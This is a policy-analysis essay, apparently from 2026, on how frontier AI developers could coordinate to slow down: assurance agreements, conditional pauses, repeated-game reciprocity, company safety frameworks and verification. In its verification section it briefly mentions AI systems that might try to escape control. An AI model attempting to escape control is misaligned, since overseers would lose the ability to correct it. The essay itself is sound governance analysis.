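In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the media, doubts that Anthropic should make this judgement about itself. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, and is willing for now to treat him as the least bad of the AI executives. But he argues that commercial pressure can distort good intentions. When Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

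Karpf also argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic, for example by making its competitors adopt tests and audits that it already uses. This doesn't show that the plan is bad. A company whose precautions put it at a disadvantage would also want a law requiring its rivals to take them. But a sincere company and one that wanted to handicap its competitors would make the same proposal, so an outsider couldn't use it to tell them apart.

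Even with no commercial pressure, the developers who decide to enter will tend to be the ones who overestimate their own care, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse. With *w* at 0.2 and *d* at 3 points, entering is worthwhile only for a developer whose system is more than 15 points safer than its rivals'. Suppose that twenty groups are thinking of starting a company, that none of them would be any safer than the existing ones, and that their estimates of the difference have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each group then has about a 7 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should enter, and the chance that at least one does so is 75 per cent.

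A company may also become less careful after it has entered. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that organisations end up speeding the arrival of advanced AI, whatever their original goal. If that is right, a founder should use the company's risk when it finishes, which may be higher than its risk at the start. If *r_c* rises from 10 to 25 per cent, an entry that seemed to prevent 4 percentage points of risk prevents only 1. The same article quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who says that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

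Amodei proposes embedded evaluators partly in response to this problem. These outsiders would examine a company's models and training and report what they found. Karpf thinks this would fail without legal force. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those banks to have supervisors. He expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

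Karpf's objection is strongest when the company can choose its evaluators or send them away. It is weaker against the legal requirements that Amodei also supports, especially if a public body appoints and pays the evaluators. Those evaluators could check a company's claims about its own safeguards and security. They would find it harder to estimate *w* and *d*, because both depend on what rivals would do if the company were not in the race.

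## Holding back on condition that others do

A developer that is unsure what its rivals will do can hold back for as long as they do, or stop for a set time to see whether they follow. This conditional restraint lets it observe some of what it would otherwise have to predict. It suits the altruistic laboratories in a stag hunt, which only need to be sure of one another. Selfish laboratories in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for cheating.

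### Agreements that bind only when enough developers sign

An *assurance agreement* takes effect only once a stated number of developers have signed it. Until then, signatories may carry on as before, so a developer can sign without risking being the only one to stop.

With a threshold harm, one developer outside the agreement can cause the whole loss, so the five laboratories need all five signatures. With additive harm they can choose the number. In the five-laboratory prisoner's dilemma, each product earns its maker 1 and costs every party 0.5, which gives selfish laboratories these results:

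| Number that hold back | Each one that holds back | Each one that proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

Three signatories are enough for each to do better than in a full race. But if the agreement takes effect with three, the two laboratories outside it do better still, so every laboratory would prefer to be one of those two. If the agreement requires all five, no laboratory can gain by staying out, because a single refusal returns all five to −1.5. That rule also lets any one laboratory block the agreement.

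Some treaties take effect once enough countries ratify them, and others only once every country on a list does. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed ratification by eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of them, and it came into force at the start of 1989. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 needs ratification by all 44 states it lists. Several, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, so it is still not in force.

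Competition law restricts what rivals can arrange among themselves, so it may prevent companies from making such agreements. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

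### Reciprocity in repeated play

Even without a court to enforce an agreement, developers can punish one another if they will face the same choice again. Suppose two selfish developers decide every year whether to develop a harmful technology. Developing it earns a developer *b* and does *x* of harm to each of them, where *b* is between *x* and 2*x*. If both hold back, each gets 0. A developer that develops alone gets *b* − *x*, which is positive, but if both develop, each gets *b* − 2*x*, which is negative.

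Let each hold back until the other proceeds, and then proceed in every later year. A developer that breaks the truce gains *b* − *x* this year and loses 2*x* − *b* in each year after that. How much the later losses matter depends on its *discount factor*, *δ*, which is the value it now places on a gain of 1 next year. The later losses are worth *δ*(2*x* − *b*)/(1 − *δ*) today. They are at least as large as the immediate gain if

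*δ* ≥ (*b* − *x*)/*x*

A discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain restraint if *b* is 1.5*x*, but a factor of 0.9 is needed if *b* is 1.9*x*. It is still an equilibrium for both developers to proceed every year, so repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The condition is much harder to meet for a technology that somebody needs to build only once. If there is a chance *g* that the current round is the last, the discount factor falls to *δ*(1 − *g*). With *b* at 1.5*x* and *δ* at 0.9, restraint breaks down when *g* is above 44 per cent. A developer about to finish the decisive system is certain to be in the last round, so its rival's threat to retaliate next year cannot deter it.

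Developers can recover some of the threat by dividing the work into stages, such as successive training runs, and agreeing on one stage at a time. This works best when nobody knows which stage will be decisive. If everyone knew, they would expect cheating in that stage regardless of what happened before it. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the stage before it or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier stage.

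### Payment and shared technology

A developer may also hold back because a rival pays it to. In the example with *b* at 1.5*x*, let *x* be 1 and suppose the leader is already proceeding. If a laggard joins in, it gains 0.5 and the leader loses 1. Any payment between 0.5 and 1 would make both better off and spare other people the harm from a second product.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why the state leading a technology race may be unable to pay a laggard to drop out. A laggard that receives the whole sum at once can keep the money and resume the race. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard can no longer catch up. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal.

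Sharing technology can succeed where payment fails. In the model, the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader passes on other discoveries. Those discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader keeps having a reason to honor the bargain. The arrangement can work even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing. But when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A laggard far behind has no threat to bargain with, and one that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to agree to stop.

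Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their real-world example, in which states that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. They think this help influenced Egypt and Ukraine, though they also credit alliances. They note the worry that such help has spread weapons technology. That worry would be greater with AI, because a method that improves a harmless system may improve a dangerous one just as much.

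### How people respond to restraint

In the models above, developers look after their own interests. Many people are more cooperative, and economists have measured how their cooperation depends on other people's. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, divided 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. A token placed in a common fund paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so it returned 1.6 in total but only 0.4 to the person who gave it.

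Each student stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. These answers had real consequences because they determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group. The students played only once, so they had no reputation to protect. Half of them gave more when the others gave more, and 30 per cent gave nothing regardless of what the others did. Another 14 per cent matched the others up to a point and then gave less. Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 later studies with more than 7,000 participants and found that roughly three fifths were conditional cooperators and one fifth were free riders.

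Most conditional cooperators give slightly less than the people they are matching. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) showed in a later experiment with 140 people that this alone can make contributions shrink from round to round, even in a group without free riders. When the harm is a threshold harm, a few free riders are enough to cause it. If a fifth of people are free riders, there is a 59 per cent chance that a laboratory's four competitors include at least one. How students play with a few tokens is a poor guide to how the heads of companies behave, but these results give no reason to think that a single refusal to reciprocate would be unusual.

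Experiments on leading by example have had mixed results. In a game by Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003), people could make money by investing in something that harmed the whole group. When one member went first and set a good example, the others invested 13 per cent less on average. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) found that when only the leader knew how much good a contribution would do, followers copied the leader and total contributions rose. When everybody knew, leading by example had no effect on the total.

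The difference matters for a laboratory that hopes others will follow it. Its competitors learn more from its decision to stop if the reason is alarming results that nobody else has seen, especially if it publishes them, than if the reason is dangers they have all discussed for years.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues name five factors that make AI companies likelier to cooperate on responsible development. We can see how four of them work in a stag hunt between two companies. Each gets 10 if both hold back and 0 if both proceed. If only one holds back, it gets −6 and the other gets 6. A company should then hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent confident that the other will. Improving any one of these figures by 4 lowers that requirement:

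| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | 10 becomes 14 | 43% |
| Low exposure | A company loses little by cooperating alone | −6 becomes −2 | 33% |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by exploiting the other's restraint | 6 becomes 2 | 43% |
| Shared downside | Both lose a lot if neither cooperates | 0 becomes −4 | 33% |

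The fifth factor, high trust, raises a company's actual confidence that others will hold back. To improve these conditions, Askell and colleagues suggest correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, working together on research problems, opening development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet ethical and safety standards. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

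The advantage of moving first may be low more often than companies assume. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that late entrants to a market often do better than the pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' work. But they wrote in 2019, and the research would do little to reassure anyone who expects the first very advanced system to be decisive.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

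A company can lower its own exposure by making its restraint temporary. Geoffrey Irving, of the new research organisation Resolution (Reed, 2026), proposed this in November 2026 in response to Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026).

In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped research on making AI more capable. It might halt only its largest training runs, or small experiments as well. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, because that is easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. It offers to work out a stronger common definition later. It moves staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training.

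Suppose that a successful joint pause would reduce the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points. If a careful company stopped permanently and the others continued, only careless companies would be developing the technology, and the risk would rise by 5 points. Stopping would therefore make sense only if it had more than a 20 per cent chance of persuading the others to stop. If the company instead paused for three months and resumed if the others hadn't joined, a failed pause might raise the risk by only half a point, and a chance of about 2.4 per cent would be enough.

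Irving also disputes Alexander's view that companies would agree to a conditional pause more easily than to an unconditional one. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and motives, which Irving thinks companies seldom do. For example, if a rival postpones its biggest training run but orders more chips, the company may not be able to tell whether the rival has joined the pause.

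His own plan has the same problem, since somebody still has to decide whether the others have joined. A company could make the decision easier by publishing a deadline and a short list of observable steps, and resuming automatically if its rivals had not taken them by then. But a rival that wanted to win would only need to wait for the deadline. This kind of pause is therefore a good way to find out whether competitors would like to stop, but it puts little pressure on those that would not.

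The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* is more optimistic about the pressure a pause would create. It predicts that if Anthropic paused for three months and outsiders could verify it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would find it very hard not to follow. Their leaders, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, have both spoken of stopping if others stop. Such statements are easy to make while everyone is still racing, and a real pause would test whether they meant them.

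The Irish Times (2026), in *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, reported in June that Anthropic wanted developers to have some way of slowing down or pausing, but warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers carried on. On 30 November the company nevertheless announced a delay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to the newest model, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

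Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes the step as a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, while other research continues. He estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He expects a longer delay from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. If the company kept to that rule as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later.

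Neither step is conditional on competitors holding back. According to CyberScoop, Amodei said he could extend the delay if Anthropic's safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January, so its length depends on Anthropic's progress. If competitors carry on as before, we will have learned little about how they would respond to an offer to stop together.

Lifland favors a plan closer to Irving's. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

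### Carlsmith on restraint

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, considers the same choice between countries in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). He imagines a 50 per cent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Beating a rival that is rushing therefore reduces the risk by 10 points, while rushing when the rival is going slowly adds 40. He infers that signalling a real willingness to cooperate makes cooperation more likely.

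Carlsmith admits that conditional restraint depends on both countries believing in the danger. A government that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush ahead whatever the other does, and would not even want an agreement that slowed everyone down. Offering to hold back if it does too won't change its mind, though evidence about the risk might.

Carlsmith also asks how long a pause should last. Delay does harm if safe superintelligence would prevent deaths and disasters from other causes. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he assumes a further 0.1 per cent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. On these figures, another year of delay must reduce the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations receive. He thinks this is easy to achieve for at least a few years. The case for a pause depends on how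 quickly the risk falls, so a pause during which nobody makes progress on safety would be hard to justify even if the danger were great.

For that reason he prefers a continuing system to one long pause followed by a return to racing. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new stage. The standard might have to change if developers outside the system were catching up.

### What company policies say about competitors

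AI companies already attach conditions to their own restraint. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was reaching dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. The stated reason, that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", is the fifth laboratory's second premise. If Anthropic had lowered its safeguards, it would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

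Under version 3, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026, the company would delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a lead. Anthropic (2026) has revised the policy several times since, most recently with version 3.4 in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company promised in an October roadmap to release a further framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

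The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework notes that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

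OpenAI's condition about overall risk is close to the right test, because it concerns added harm. The increase in risk that Anthropic described in 2024 may not be small. Suppose three companies each have a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a disaster with their safeguards and a 5 per cent risk without them, and the risks are independent. If all three keep their safeguards, the yearly risk of at least one disaster is about 3 per cent. If one company abandons them, the risk rises to about 6.9 per cent. If the other two then do the same, it reaches about 14.3 per cent, so they add more risk than the first company did.

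A careless release by one company could therefore loosen the rules at several others. The clauses cover what happens when a competitor is less careful, but include no promise to stop if named competitors also stop. With such a promise, a company could turn a remark like Altman's or Hassabis's into an assurance agreement.

### Checking, cheating and failed attempts

All of these arrangements depend on developers detecting violations soon enough. In the repeated game, if cheating goes undetected for *k* rounds, the condition for restraint becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ (*b* − *x*)/*x*. With *b* at 1.5*x*, monthly rounds and a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, the condition holds if detection takes six months but not if it takes seven.

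The parties to a pause need to agree on what it forbids before anyone can check compliance. *AI breakout time* lists several options: freezing every company where it is, letting laggards catch up with the leader, banning capabilities above a danger line, or limiting how many chips any one organisation holds. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape control. She fears that people are planning to verify commitments that aren't yet defined clearly enough to check.

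Embedded evaluators would help with part of this, because they could see whether a training run had stopped. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. Checking is harder between countries. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes methods that one country can use alone from those that need the other's cooperation. Carlsmith thinks controlling the supply of advanced chips is promising, because it depends on very few producers. He is more worried about research into better algorithms, which needs little equipment and is easy to hide. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system every year, a country that had hidden an eighth of that power could build the system after three years. Inspectors would therefore find a pause steadily harder to enforce.

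False alarms can also end an agreement. If inspectors had a 5 per cent chance each month of wrongly reporting a violation, and one report ended the agreement, the agreement would have only a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year. Developers can avoid this by responding to a first report with an investigation or a short suspension. But a milder response also reduces the penalty for cheating, so they have to decide whether they are more worried about ending the agreement over a false alarm or punishing a real violation too lightly.

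A failed attempt at joint restraint can do lasting damage. An assurance agreement that never gets enough signatures does its supporters little harm, because nobody has stopped work, but a company that has paused alone loses time, revenue and perhaps staff. Carlsmith adds that a badly planned pause could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Chips and methods might also accumulate during the pause, Carlsmith notes, and AI might then advance too suddenly for society to adapt.

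Failure may also make people less willing to try again, as it did in Falk and Szech's charity experiment. Suppose that a failed three-month pause reduced the chance of a later, better-prepared agreement from 20 to 15 per cent, and that this agreement would lower the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points. The failure would add one percentage point of risk, on top of the half point from lost ground. The company would need about a 7 per cent chance of success to justify trying, up from 2.4 per cent. It could improve its odds by privately asking its rivals, before announcing anything, what evidence would persuade them to join.
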